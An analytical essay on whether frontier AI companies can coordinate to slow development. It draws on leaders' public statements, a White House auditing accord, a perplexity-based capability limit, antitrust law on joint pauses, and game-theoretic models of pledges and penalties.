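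The list of signatories may matter more than the request. It includes Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Each company could already guess that senior people at its rivals were worried, but after July it could see their names in public and know that everyone else could see them too.

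The statement provides useful information about the signers' payoffs, but less about what their companies will do. A chief scientist may want a slower pace and still expect a race, for the reason given in the statement.

### Four leaders agree in nine hours

Amodei's September essay also called for frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that other AI leaders responded the same Saturday. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns a competing lab, wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

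Nobody can tell whether the companies are keeping to these public endorsements, because the four men didn't say how fast was too fast. Berkowitz doubted that they agreed on what "slow" meant. He also thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown by legislators. If so, a developer that meant to race had nearly as much reason to join in as one that didn't, so its rivals should learn little about its plans from its endorsement.

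Altman had made a more costly announcement the day before, when he told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. A company might delay a public offering for other reasons, but usually not just to look careful. He also called Amodei's evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

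David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His challenge made doing nothing riskier for the companies, though less so for a company that expects him to criticize it either way.

An American pact could also last only a limited time. Amodei warned in the essay that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every company knows roughly when the lead will run out, each can foresee a last round in which the threat of a renewed race no longer deters anyone. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

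### A joint pledge to hire auditors

The nearest thing to a joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

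Rivals can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that missed the deadline would embarrass itself in front of a government it needs. But an auditor, like Anthropic's evaluators, doesn't require a company to hold back, so all six companies could keep this pledge and still race at full speed. The pledge would help a later agreement mainly by shortening the detection lag, provided the auditors look at the pace of development and can tell outsiders what they find.

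In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It wants evaluators to monitor these figures, which it expects to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace. A rival could then check for that change, which would be better evidence of restraint than a press release.

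### A limit on how well models predict text

On the day Amodei announced the training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that all the leading developers could share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles: the limits should evolve, and a developer should have to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" to pass each threshold. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal sets no final cap on capability, but it could still slow a race if developers had to stop at each threshold until they met the standard.

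They would need a way to tell when someone had reached a threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at position i, its loss over N positions is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pN),

and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower numbers are better, so a limit would be a floor that no developer could go below until it had shown that it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

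Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, acknowledging that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI had gone first at some disadvantage to itself, and Anthropic had reciprocated without a contract. Such exchanges could build trust, though the stakes here were far smaller than in a slowdown. They could also do some harm, since in the earliest formal model of the AI race, knowing more about rivals' progress can make teams take more risks.

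Kaplan welcomed the effort and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Two companies must also measure loss on the same text to compare their results.

Leaving out the second stage of training could be a serious problem for a self-enforcing limit. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer could stay within the loss limit and race by using reinforcement learning instead. Against a rival that was truly restraining itself, its payoff would be 9.5, which is 0.5 more than from joint restraint. Each developer would keep the limit, since they would give up little by doing so, but would still race in the stage of training that the limit doesn't measure.

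### What antitrust law does to an explicit agreement

Companies that want to avoid this problem would have to agree on more details, and each detail increases the legal risk. American courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal in themselves, as they do price fixing. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output. He compares three versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the proposal, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

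- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is much higher.

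Safety might not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from an engineering association that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who needn't follow a lenient federal policy.

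He also points out that notification, verification and consequences for defection, which help a pause work, would also prove that an agreement existed. The subscribers who sued in September could cite none of these, only Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies. If a court treats the essay and replies as an agreement, developers could face liability for statements too vague to help them coordinate much. If it doesn't, they will have some evidence that the law lets them talk publicly about slowing down, but not that it lets them settle the terms.

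Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Felstead's analysis supports him on steps a company takes alone. Amodei asked for the government's help with coordination between companies.

### Restraint without an agreement

The safest legal course is for each company to slow down by itself and watch what the others do. Pachocki's proposal partly follows this pattern. As Kaplan describes it, each lab could use the measure on its own and adopt "common limits". A public number of this kind might become a focal point without a signed agreement.

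Tacit restraint makes the better equilibrium harder to reach, though, because the developers have to guess what that equilibrium is. They might delay training runs, wait before using new models internally, or stop training at a certain loss. If two developers each picked one of these at random, they would choose the same one only a third of the time. A developer that postponed a training run might see its rival start one on schedule and wrongly conclude that the rival wasn't holding back, when it was doing so in another way.

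The developers also lose the benefit of talking, which often helped players coordinate in the stag hunt experiments and would make misunderstandings easier to clear up. Suppose each of two restraining developers has a 5% chance per quarter of doing something that looks like racing, such as releasing a strong model that it finished months earlier. The chance that neither does so in three years is about 29%. If both used trigger strategies, they would probably end up racing even though neither had cheated. An agreement could define a breach and give an accused developer a chance to explain itself, but those provisions would again be evidence of an agreement.

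### What a penalty would add

Han and colleagues studied penalties for broken pledges in 2021, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They modeled a race in which companies could join a binding agreement to develop safely or go their own way. The other companies or an institution sanctioned only those that joined and then broke the agreement. Punishing every risky developer could suppress useful innovation, but this voluntary scheme led to good outcomes for society across the short races they modeled.

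A penalty can also remove much of the need for trust, if the pact takes effect only when everyone joins. Suppose our two developers are in the prisoner's dilemma, and each may sign a pact with a fine of 8 for racing. If either refuses, the pact lapses and both race, for 7 each. If both sign and one restrains, the other gets 9 by restraining and 2 by racing. If one races, the other gets 0 by restraining and −1 by racing. Each therefore restrains whatever it expects of the other, and both get 9. Signing raises a developer's payoff by 2 if its rival also signs, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A developer can therefore sign and restrain without being 87.5% sure that its rival will restrain.

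The fine has to be large for this to work. With a fine of 2, each developer would still need to be about 83% sure that the other would show restraint. If auditors caught only half of all breaches, the fine would have to be above 14 to have the same effect as a fine above 7 that was always imposed.

None of the 2026 pledges is known to carry a penalty on that scale, and companies that wrote one into a private agreement would increase their antitrust risk. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes speed limits and a government power to block dangerous training runs. Under laws like these, the government would enforce the limits, so developers wouldn't need a self-enforcing agreement. A more modest law could follow Han and colleagues and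 penalize only companies that broke a pledge they had chosen to make. But the law would have to make pledging attractive, or the most reckless developer would stay out and the pact would lapse.

Until there is such a law, the penalties come mostly from employees, customers and the press. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to seem like a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Recruits may reward a company for hosting evaluators but be less willing to join one that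 fell behind by keeping its word.
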